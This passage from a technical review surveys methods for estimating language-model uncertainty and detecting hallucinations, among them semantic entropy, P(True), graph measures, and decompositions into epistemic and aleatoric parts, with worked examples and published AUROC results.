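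Dividing the score by the number of tokens removes this bias, and both answers then score 0.105. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) make this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but note that it has little theoretical justification. The correction can also hide one unlikely token among many likely ones. Suppose a twenty-token answer contains a drug dose with a probability of 0.05, and the other nineteen tokens each have a probability of 0.99. The corrected score is the same as if every token had a probability of 0.85, which looks safe. Scoring only the five-token claim that contains the dose lowers that figure to 0.54.

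Token entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If a single alternative has the other half, the entropy is 0.69 nats, or one bit. If fifty alternatives share the other half equally, the entropy is 2.65 nats. The chosen token affects sequence probability equally in both cases. The mean token entropy of an answer is the average entropy over all its tokens.

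### Asking the model about its answer

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) distinguishes the probability a model assigns to an answer from P(True), the probability it assigns to that answer being true, and from the confidence it states in words, such as "61%" or "medium confidence".

Farquhar and colleagues' version of P(True) first shows the model other answers it gave to the same question, along with up to 20 solved examples.

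Stated confidence is a number the model writes, so using it doesn't require access to the model's token probabilities. Models also hedge with words such as "probably" and "might", which a second model can convert into a number.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy starts from several answers to the same question. A second model compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore belong together. The score is the entropy over the groups:

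semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

The original version of semantic entropy computes each group's probability from the token probabilities of its answers. A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of answers that fall into each group.

One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes gave G12D instead. Suppose that out of ten answers, seven say G12C, two say G12D and one names another protein. The discrete version gives

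−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Now suppose all ten answers are G12D. They form one group with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would also give 0.

The 0.80 describes the question, not any particular answer. A reader who sees "G12D" gets the same score as one who sees "G12C", although seven of the ten answers support one and only two support the other. To score a single claim, a program can count how many of the repeated answers agree with it.

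Grouping also requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers means the same thing. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes gave "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". Their program put these in separate groups, so the entropy was high even though the answers were compatible.

### Graph measures

Graph measures replace this yes-or-no decision with a similarity score from 0 to 1. A second model scores each pair of answers, and a program treats the answers as points joined by links whose strength is the score. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming, and two graph measures, Deg and EigV, had the best overall results.

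Deg is 1 minus the average similarity. For M answers, counting each answer's similarity of 1 with itself,

Deg = 1 − (sum of all pairwise similarities) / M²

EigV estimates how many different meanings the answers contain. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, and Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, both give the formula. If W is the table of similarities and D is a table with the row totals of W on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

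L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

where I is the identity matrix and the λₖ are the eigenvalues of L, numbers that reflect how the points are connected. Each group with no links to the rest produces one eigenvalue of 0, which adds 1 to the sum. If all similarities are either 0 or 1, EigV is exactly the number of groups. Partial similarities, like that between the two BSkyB dates, give values in between.

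| Ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) | Deg | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 3 |
| All different | 2.30 | 0.90 | 10 |
| All the same and right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All the same and wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Which scores need access to probabilities?

OpenAI's refusal to release token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra rules out several of these scores for that model.

| Score | Needs token probabilities? | Extra work |
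|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Yes | None |
| Token entropy | Yes, including those of words not chosen | None |
| P(True) | Yes, for one token | One short request |
| Stated confidence | No | At most one short request |
| Hedging words | No | A second model reads the answer |
| Semantic entropy | Yes, but not in the discrete version | About ten answers, compared with one another |
| Deg and EigV | No | Several answers, compared with one another |

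### The 2024 test of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues published their test in *Nature* in June 2024. They used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all old by now, and 400 questions from each of five collections covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. They left out the passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them.

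Each model answered every question ten times, and GPT-3.5 grouped the answers that had the same meaning. Each model also answered every question once at a low temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random. The researchers marked this answer as right or wrong and tested how well each score predicted the errors.

Across the 30 combinations of model and collection, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without grouping reached 0.691, so grouping by meaning added about 0.10. P(True) reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.687. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the original, which matters when a model's probabilities are unavailable.

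Semantic entropy's AUROC also stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive.

### Eighty models and one answer each

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, so a score that needs only one answer would be useful. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared three such scores on 80 models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from physics to law. One score was the length-corrected token probability, another was the confidence the model stated as a number, and the third was based on a Llama 4 model's reading of the hedging words in the answer.

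The score based on hedging words did best, with average AUROC and calibration error both about 10% better than the next-best score's. Its AUROC and calibration were almost unrelated across models, so a model whose hedges matched its accuracy did not necessarily hedge more on its wrong answers.

More accurate models did not always give better uncertainty scores. One large Qwen3 model answered about 67% of the questions correctly, about 15 percentage points below GPT-4.1, yet its scores were among the best with all three methods. Models that reason before answering tended to be better calibrated. Scores were worse at separating right from wrong answers in law and history than in mathematics and physics, with AUROC more than 10% lower.

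Part of the advantage of hedging words may come from the second model, a Llama 4 model that rated the answers. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the second model tended to rate their answers as uncertain when they did. Many of these answers were wrong, so the score looked good even though the small model had expressed no doubt. Tao and colleagues checked the second model's ratings only in a small experiment. Their prompt also specified the format for expressing uncertainty, so a model's hedging may be less informative when a doctor asks an ordinary question without such instructions.

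### Long answers

Repeated answers are harder to compare when each is several paragraphs long. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *LUQ* that methods for short answers rate long answers to the same question as very similar, even when their details differ. Their method splits an answer into sentences and checks how far the other answers entail each one. On biographies, the correlation between the method's uncertainty score and the share of correct facts was −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and −0.60 for GPT-4, where −1 would be perfect. Deg had succeeded on short answers, but its correlation on biographies was only −0.04 for GPT-4.

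These correlations use one score per biography. Farquhar and colleagues also scored single claims, using 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three times, and computed semantic entropy over the new answers and the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

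Separate questions help with a problem described in *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026). A model writes each word to fit the words before it. If it gets a person's profession wrong in the first sentence, it may invent a career to match, and several sampled biographies can contain the same false story. In the paper's example, the model gave inconsistent answers when asked only about the profession.

Their method therefore uses up to three questions about each claim, asked in a fresh conversation. It measures how often the answers contradict that claim or earlier ones. Each contradiction also raises the uncertainty of later claims, with less effect on those further along in the text. On biographies of mostly little-known people, the average agreement between claims and separate answers was 0.93 for GPT-4o but 0.68 for a Mistral model. On better-known topics, it was above 0.9 for all five models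 they compared.

Counting how many sampled biographies entail a claim worked well in these tests, scoring 0.83 on average at separating true from false claims, where higher is better. Length-corrected token probability scored 0.62. The token entropy of answers to separate questions scored 0.71, so asking separate questions did not by itself beat counting. A real weakness of counting is that long answers can repeat the same false story, but it was still useful here.

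### Do these scores only measure consistency?

Chen and colleagues argue that most current methods are a form of clustering, or sorting items into groups without knowing the right grouping. Semantic entropy does this explicitly. EigV uses the mathematics of spectral clustering, a standard technique for finding groups in a network, but stops just before assigning each answer to a group. Clustering can show how closely items fit together, but not whether a group corresponds to anything real. Chen and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a model's answers agree with each other and cannot detect an error that the model repeats.

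For semantic entropy and the graph measures, this follows from the formulas. The last two rows of the table above are identical because the calculation doesn't take into account whether the answers are true.

The argument is weaker for P(True), which doesn't compare answers and which Chen and colleagues say works by a different mechanism from the other methods. They say that it sorts the model's internal states into regions of high and low confidence, and in their plot, answers with high and low P(True) lie apart. But the model computes the probability of "True" from those same internal states, so some separation is likely whatever the score measures.

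Their argument does not apply to token entropy, length-corrected probability, comparisons between separately trained models, or classifiers trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong. They favour the classifiers because the labels add outside information about what is true.

They also object that the scores depend on arbitrary settings. At a temperature of zero, a model gives the same answer every time, so semantic entropy is always 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. Different scores flag different questions, too. On a set of science questions, they took the 10% with the highest uncertainty under each score. From the overlap they report, semantic entropy and EigV shared about 24% of these questions, and semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This low overlap is a good reason not to trust any one score's list. It also suggests that the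 scores do not all measure the same thing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are all one method.

Chen and colleagues argue that a score used for safety has to separate right answers from wrong ones. A doctor who uses the score to decide what to check would surely agree. A critic could reply that uncertainty should describe what a model believes, so the score should show high confidence when the model firmly believes something false. Chen and colleagues accept this for research on models, but not for safety. They add that researchers already judge scores by AUROC, which uses labels of correctness.

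Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.79, but Chen and colleagues argue that such averages mostly reflect easy cases, in which a model is unsure and wrong. On their account, the score doesn't show that consistency is a good enough guide to truth.

Farquhar and colleagues had already limited their claim in much the same way. They said that semantic entropy detects only "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random numbers used to pick tokens. They excluded systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data. The two groups therefore agree on which errors the method misses, and Chen and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to people who use semantic entropy as a general detector of falsehood. How much the criticism matters in practice depends on how many of a model's errors are confident ones.

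### How common are confident errors?

Farquhar and colleagues thought that arbitrary errors were one of the main kinds of error. They inferred this from semantic entropy outperforming the trained classifier, even though the classifier can also detect other kinds.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied confident errors by having nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer trivia and school science questions. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

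Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Repeating the question therefore misses a larger share of a larger model's errors. This is consistent with Ou and colleagues' finding that larger models get lower uncertainty scores, although the scores could also be lower because larger models make fewer errors.

The exact share depends on the definition. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, half that of the *Nature* study, which makes answers more alike and so increases the number of self-consistent errors. But requiring 15 matching answers reduces that number, because an error that a model gives 95% of the time would pass this test in only 46% of cases. Results from trivia and science questions also don't show how often current models make confident errors about a patient or a contract.

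Tan and colleagues then tested several scores on each kind of error separately, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the models and both question sets.

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Length-corrected token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
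| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy does poorly here almost by definition. Self-consistent errors have an entropy of about 0, and no correct answer can score lower. If 90% of the correct answers also have an entropy of 0, they tie with the errors. The AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.45.

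The other rows are more informative. Chen and colleagues' argument does not apply to token probability, which does not involve grouping, but token probability was still hardly better than guessing on self-consistent errors. P(True) was usually better than guessing, so it contains some information that repeated answers lack. The trained classifier did best among the scores that use only the answering model, but its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other. A hospital that trained such a classifier on one type of question could not assume it would be as accurate on another.

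An overall AUROC can hide this weakness. If inconsistent and self-consistent errors are compared with the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind of error is. For one Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. If a fifth of the errors were self-consistent, the overall AUROC would be 0.80, close to the *Nature* result, even though semantic entropy would miss those errors. If half were self-consistent, the overall AUROC would be 0.67.

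A second model can help because models often make different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But the Llama model is much larger, so the overlap may be low simply because it answered more of the questions correctly. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to a second model and trained another classifier on that model's internal states. The last row of the table shows the result of combining the two classifiers. The combined score is not purely intrinsic, because it uses a second model and labelled answers.

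### Missing knowledge, ambiguous questions and several right answers

A model's answers can vary for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions to separate the causes. GPT-5 wrote most of the questions, and people checked and corrected them.

The first question in each set has one right answer, so a model's doubt about it should come from missing knowledge. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential. One example replaces the names of three football tournaments with "those tournaments" in a question about the first club to win all three. The correct response is to ask for clarification.

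They tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The table averages their results across the three models, using the prediction rejection ratio with up to 75% of the answers discarded. The "ambiguous" column includes both ambiguous and clear questions. CoCoA multiplies mean token entropy by how much the answer differs from repeated answers to the same question.

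| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Ambiguous | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| EigV | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| CoCoA | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Stated confidence | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| P(True) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

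When questions had several right answers, the scores based on probabilities or repeated answers performed only slightly worse, while stated confidence performed much worse. In theory, several right answers should cause serious trouble. If a model asked to name a desert animal divides its probability equally among twenty correct answers, each has a probability of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 3.0, although none is wrong. Semantic entropy would be high too. Wrong answers must still have stood out for the scores based on probabilities or repeated answers to worsen so little.

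Ambiguous questions weakened the scores more. The models rarely asked for clarification. Llama did so for 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, Qwen for 0.7% and Gemma for none. They usually picked one interpretation and answered as if the question were clear. When a model picks the same interpretation every time, its answers agree and semantic entropy is low. Stated confidence held up best, and for Qwen it was the best of the 20 scores tested on this task, at 0.56.

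P(True)'s performance varied greatly between models. On questions with one right answer, its ratio was 0.36 for Qwen but −0.23 for Llama, which is worse than discarding answers at random. Yet Tan and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.80 for P(True) with the same Llama model on inconsistent errors. The two groups used different questions and asked for the verdict in different ways. Tan and colleagues offered "True" and "False" as options A and B and read the probability of "A". A hospital or law firm would have to test P(True) with its own model and prompt before using it.

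A semantic entropy of 0.80 could come from any of the three causes, so a reviewer can't tell from the number alone whether to look something up, ask what the user meant, or do nothing because several answers are right.

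## Can uncertainty be traced to the examples in the prompt or to the model itself?

Several methods split a model's uncertainty into parts to find out why it is uncertain. They usually do this by changing something in the prompt and measuring how much the answer changes. Nearly all use the same formula, but researchers disagree about which part is aleatoric (due to noise or ambiguity) and which is epistemic (due to missing knowledge).

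### Inferring a hidden task

In-context learning means picking up a task from solved examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. Suppose a prompt contains six referral letters, each labelled "urgent" or "not urgent", and a seventh without a label. The prompt doesn't state the rule behind the labels, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

A popular theory treats this as Bayesian inference, in which new evidence makes some explanations more probable and others less. The examples change the probabilities of the tasks that might lie behind them, and the model's answer is an average over those tasks:

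p(answer | letter, examples) = Σ p(answer | letter, task) × p(task | examples)

The six letters might fit two rules equally well. One rule marks a letter as urgent if the symptoms are severe, the other if the patient takes a blood thinner. The seventh patient has mild symptoms and takes apixaban, so "urgent" has a probability of 0.1 under the symptom rule and 0.9 under the blood-thinner rule, which average to 0.5. If more examples raise the probability of the blood-thinner rule to 0.95, the probability of "urgent" rises to 0.86.

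### Splitting the entropy

A probability of 0.5 could also come from two rules that both give 0.5. The formula that separates average entropy from disagreement between models also works for tasks and example sets, and it tells these cases apart. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the predictions under different tasks, or with different sets of examples, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be their weights. The averaged prediction is

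p̄(y) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y)

and its entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σₖ wₖ Σᵧ pₖ(y) log p̄(y)

Replacing log p̄(y) with log pₖ(y) − log [pₖ(y) / p̄(y)] splits this into two sums:

H(p̄) = Σₖ wₖ H(pₖ) + Σₖ wₖ Σᵧ pₖ(y) log [pₖ(y) / p̄(y)]

total entropy = average entropy + disagreement

The disagreement is the mutual information between the answer and k, which is how much someone would learn about the answer, on average, by finding out which task or example set was used. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if all the predictions are the same.

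For two equally weighted example sets and a yes-or-no question, the formula gives these values in bits:

| P(yes) with one set | P(yes) with the other | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two rows have equal totals but need different remedies. In the top row, the choice of examples largely determines the answer, so it would help to find out which set represents the task better. In the bottom row, switching sets changes nothing.

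### Varying the examples

The best-known attempt to use this split for in-context learning is now mainly of historical interest. Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, tested it on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models had to classify sentences by choosing a number from a list, such as 0 for sadness or 4 for fear. For each test sentence, the program

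1. draws four sets of labelled examples from the training data and puts each set in front of the sentence;
2. runs beam search with each set, which keeps the ten most probable continuations instead of only one;
3. finds the token that names the label in each continuation and combines the probabilities for each label;
4. enters the results in a matrix with one column per example set and one row per label.

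After rescaling each column so that it adds up to 1, they compute

epistemic uncertainty = (1/L) Σⱼ H(column j)

aleatoric uncertainty = H(sum of all columns, rescaled) − (1/L) Σⱼ H(column j)

where L is the number of example sets. If two sets give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these formulas label 0.469 bits epistemic and 0.531 bits aleatoric. The standard Bayesian labels are the other way round.

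Ling and colleagues attribute disagreement between example sets to the data, since the examples are data, and attribute whatever uncertainty remains with a fixed set to the model. They use beam search as a substitute for comparing many versions of the model, but the ten continuations it produces all come from one model. What they call epistemic uncertainty is therefore close to the ordinary entropy of that model's label probabilities, averaged over four prompts.

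They tested how well each part separated wrong classifications from right ones, choosing the examples either at random or with at least one per label. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three model sizes and both ways of choosing examples.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions (six labels) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Financial news (three labels) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
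| Film reviews (two labels) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical or not (two labels) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| News topics (four labels) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Average entropy had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 27 of the 30 combinations of task, model and way of choosing examples. One exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on emotions, with one example per label, where semantic entropy scored 0.70 and average entropy 0.69. Semantic entropy also had a larger area under the precision-recall curve in seven combinations. With the 70-billion-parameter model and random examples on news topics, that area was 0.40 for semantic entropy and 0.31 for average entropy, although semantic entropy had the lower AUROC. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which can't help much when every answer is a single number.

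Some of these classifiers were also too weak to be useful. With randomly chosen examples in the prompt, the smallest model labelled only 38% of the financial sentences correctly, while guessing among the three labels would get 33%.

### What irrelevant examples did

If disagreement measures uncertainty due to the examples, bad examples should affect it. Ling and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter model the emotion task with examples from financial news, and then with examples about grammar, which have nothing to do with emotions. With the grammar examples, disagreement's AUROC for detecting misclassified sentences fell from 0.59 or 0.60 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The AUROC for average entropy stayed at about 0.67.

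They also tried to detect the irrelevant examples. Average entropy, which they attribute to the model, separated prompts with grammar examples from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.94. Disagreement, which they attribute to the examples, reached only 0.61, even though the problem was in the examples. Ling and colleagues suggest that example sets already vary so much that disagreement is a poor signal. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that when every set is irrelevant, the model may be unsure with each of them, which raises average entropy, but the sets need not lead to different answers.

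The method is also limited for checking claims because it needs a short list of possible answers. In free text, it can't identify which tokens carry the meaning. A user could turn a claim into a yes-or-no question about whether it is true, but Ling and colleagues tested the method only on classification.

### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had earlier used the same formula in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, but they varied the question instead of the examples. For example, given "Who is the president of this country?", a language model writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US." The answering model then responds to each clarified question several times.

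If the answers differ between clarifications but agree within each, the question was ambiguous, so Hou and colleagues call the disagreement aleatoric. They use the average entropy of the answers within each clarification to estimate epistemic uncertainty, because it measures the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear. They acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition and assumes ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

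One experiment with GPT-3.5 tested whether the disagreement could identify ambiguous questions in a sample of 200 from AmbigQA, a dataset of questions that people have labeled for ambiguity.

| Score | AUROC for ambiguous questions |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between clarifications written by people | 0.90 |
| Disagreement between clarifications written by GPT-4 | 0.72 |
| Disagreement between clarifications written by a small Llama model | 0.67 |
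| Semantic entropy | 0.55 |
| Average entropy over five sets of in-context examples | 0.54 |

The gap between 0.90 and 0.72 suggests that writing good clarifications is the hard part. Sometimes the ambiguity becomes apparent only after reading several Wikipedia pages.

The bottom row shows a direct test of varying the examples. Hou and colleagues used the standard labels for this baseline, so they expected average entropy to be higher for ambiguous questions, but it was 0.13 for ambiguous and unambiguous questions alike. They conclude that changing the examples is a poor substitute for changing the model's parameters.

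Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep Hou's labels but replace the yes-or-no grouping of answers with degrees of similarity. Their example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about a team or a player. If the model always names the same team when asked about teams and the same player when asked about players, the average entropy is 0 and all the uncertainty comes from the question. On AmbigQA, their method raised the AUROC for ambiguous questions from 0.63 to 0.69 with Phi-4, but only from 0.595 to 0.604 with Llama 4 Maverick.

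### Probing with extra questions

Other researchers keep the standard labels, which classify disagreement between possible tasks as epistemic because more examples would show which task is right. This disagreement is hard to measure because the tasks are hidden. A program can read the model's prediction averaged over the tasks, but it can't obtain the prediction under each task separately.

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, get around this with auxiliary queries, which are extra questions whose answers the model generates. They add one such question and a generated answer to the examples, then put the original question to the model again. They repeat this with other generated answers and average the entropy of the replies. This average is an upper bound on the aleatoric uncertainty, so subtracting it from the total uncertainty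 gives a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

The two rules for urgent letters show how this works. The total is 1 bit, of which 0.469 is aleatoric. Suppose the auxiliary query is another letter about a patient with mild symptoms who takes a blood thinner. If the imagined answer is "urgent", the blood-thinner rule becomes 90% probable, and the probability that the original letter is urgent becomes

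0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

which has an entropy of 0.680 bits. An imagined "not urgent" gives the mirror image and the same entropy. The upper bound on aleatoric uncertainty is therefore 0.680 bits, and the lower bound on epistemic uncertainty is 0.320, whereas the true value is 0.531. Adding a second query of the same kind lowers the upper bound to 0.589. A query whose answer depended entirely on the rule would bring it down to exactly 0.469. The program therefore searches for the queries that give the lowest bound.

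Jayasekera and colleagues report that the two parts behave much like those of a true Bayesian model in their experiments, and that the epistemic part helps detect inputs unlike the examples.

### Does the model really infer a task?

These bounds hold only if the model acts like a Bayesian reasoner. One requirement is exchangeability, which means that the model's predictions must not depend on the order of the examples. De Finetti's theorem shows that exchangeable predictions can always be written as an average over a hidden parameter, which here represents the task. Language models often violate exchangeability, since reordering the examples can change their answers. Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge that this casts doubt on whether a hidden task exists.

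To come closer to the theory, they average the model's predictions over shuffled orders of the examples. They also reject auxiliary queries that change the original prediction too much. A question that the model invents and answers itself adds no evidence, so averaging over its possible answers should leave the prediction unchanged. These corrections make the combined procedure more Bayesian, but they don't show that the model infers a task when a doctor enters a single prompt in the usual way.

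Ling and colleagues likewise describe the Bayesian account as more of a hypothesis. The entropy formula doesn't depend on it, because average entropy and disagreement can be calculated for any set of predictions. But the disagreement shows how much the model has yet to learn about the task only if the account is right.

### Reading the task from inside the model

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, look for the hidden task in the model's internal states. They build on earlier work on function vectors, which are lists of numbers that seem to represent a task. Adding one to a model's internal state can make the model perform the task without any examples.

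The vectors come from attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the relevant heads, the researchers give the model examples with shuffled labels, which usually makes its answers worse. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled prompts. If the right answer becomes more probable, that head probably carries information about the task. They keep the 20 heads with the largest effect.

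Chung and colleagues build a self-function vector from the current prompt alone, whereas an ordinary function vector averages over many prompts. They add up the outputs of the 20 heads at the prompt's last token, add the resulting vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers, and let the calculation continue. The entropy of the resulting prediction is their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and they treat the rest of the total uncertainty as epistemic.

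The theory calls for an average over many possible tasks, but in practice the method uses a single vector. Averaging over several vectors made little difference in the paper's experiments. With only one, though, the remainder no longer truly measures disagreement. The new prediction can have higher entropy than the original, which would make the epistemic part negative. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, which companies that sell a model through an online service don't usually provide.

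### Testing the split under control

Chung and colleagues also built tests in which they know what caused the uncertainty. They made multiple-choice questions from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and changed the prompts in three ways:

- They gave some of the examples wrong labels, which adds noise and should raise aleatoric uncertainty.
- They asked questions with two right answers and varied how many of the examples also had two, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty too.
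- They reworded the final question and inserted special characters, so that it looked less like anything familiar. This should raise epistemic uncertainty and leave the aleatoric part alone.

The table gives rank correlations between the amount of change and each score for LLaMA-2-70B. A value of 1 means the score always rises as the change gets larger, and 0 means no consistent relation.

| Change to the prompt | Ideal for an aleatoric score | Total entropy | Ling and colleagues' method | Self-function vector |
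|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | High | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Examples with two answers | High | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.29 |
| Altered question | Near 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The self-function vector was best in all three tests, but its lead over total entropy was modest. When the researchers repeated the wrong-label test on all 25 combinations of five models and five sets of questions, the average correlation was 0.46 for the self-function vector and 0.45 for total entropy. The vector therefore responded to label noise hardly better than total entropy, which doesn't separate uncertainty due to the examples from uncertainty due to the model.

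Results for altered questions were also mixed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was almost the same for the aleatoric estimate (0.29) as for total entropy (0.30), so the method failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For Mistral-7B, the aleatoric correlation was close to 0, as intended, but so was the correlation for total entropy, and a low value is easy to reach when total entropy barely changes. In separate experiments on artificial data, both kinds of uncertainty changed in every test when the model was small, and they separated better as models grew.

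### The same formula with opposite names

Varying the wording of a prompt gives another way to split uncertainty. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) calls the disagreement between answers to paraphrased prompts epistemic. The table compares the names used for each split, and its top row shows the standard method for separately trained models.

| Who | What they vary | Disagreement | Average entropy (or variance) |
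|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian practice | Models | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Jayasekera and colleagues | Hidden tasks, through auxiliary queries | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Chung and colleagues | Hidden tasks, through internal states | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| *Mapping from Meaning* | Paraphrases | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Hou and colleagues, baseline | Example sets | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
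| Ling and colleagues, entropy version | Example sets | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Ling and colleagues, variance version | Decoding settings | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Hou and colleagues, main method | Clarifications | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Walha and colleagues | Clarifications | Aleatoric | Epistemic |

Hou's baseline and Ling's entropy method both vary the example sets, but they give opposite names to the two parts of the uncertainty. Someone who reads that "epistemic uncertainty" detects errors well needs to know which paper the claim comes from, because in Ling's experiments the term means average entropy, which most other papers call aleatoric uncertainty.

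Even Ling and colleagues seem to have mixed up the names of the two kinds of uncertainty. For the 13-billion-parameter model on the emotion task, their main results give an AUROC of about 0.68 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.59 for aleatoric, but a later passage reverses the two figures.

Their variance version is for models whose token probabilities aren't available. It measures how much the average answer changes between decoding settings, such as temperature, and they call this change epistemic uncertainty. This fits their view that decoding settings belong to the model and examples belong to the data, but "epistemic" now refers to the disagreement between settings, where before it referred to the average.

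### Separating ambiguity from chance

The reversed names can suggest the wrong remedy. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) shows that Hou's labels are justified only if the answer is fully determined once the question is clear. Suppose a doctor asks whether a particular patient will have a stroke this year, and the true probability is 10%. A perfect model would assign that same probability, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. Hou's method would label this uncertainty epistemic, which suggests improving the model, but no model could do better with the same information.

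Vashurin and colleagues therefore vary both the clarifications and the models, and split the total into three parts:

total entropy = residual aleatoric + specification + epistemic

The specification part is the disagreement between clarifications, and it shows how much it would help to ask the user what she meant. The epistemic part is the disagreement between models. The aleatoric part is the entropy left when both the clarification and the model are fixed.

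They tested this with two groups of fine-tuned Gemma models and one group of four different models. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each question. Some questions came with a passage from which the researchers had removed the key information, and others were naturally ambiguous ones from AmbigQA. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROCs.

| Score | Passage with information removed | Ambiguous question | Wrong answer to a clear question |
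|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.53–0.72 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Epistemic | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Total of the three parts | 0.66–0.76 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.73–0.81 |
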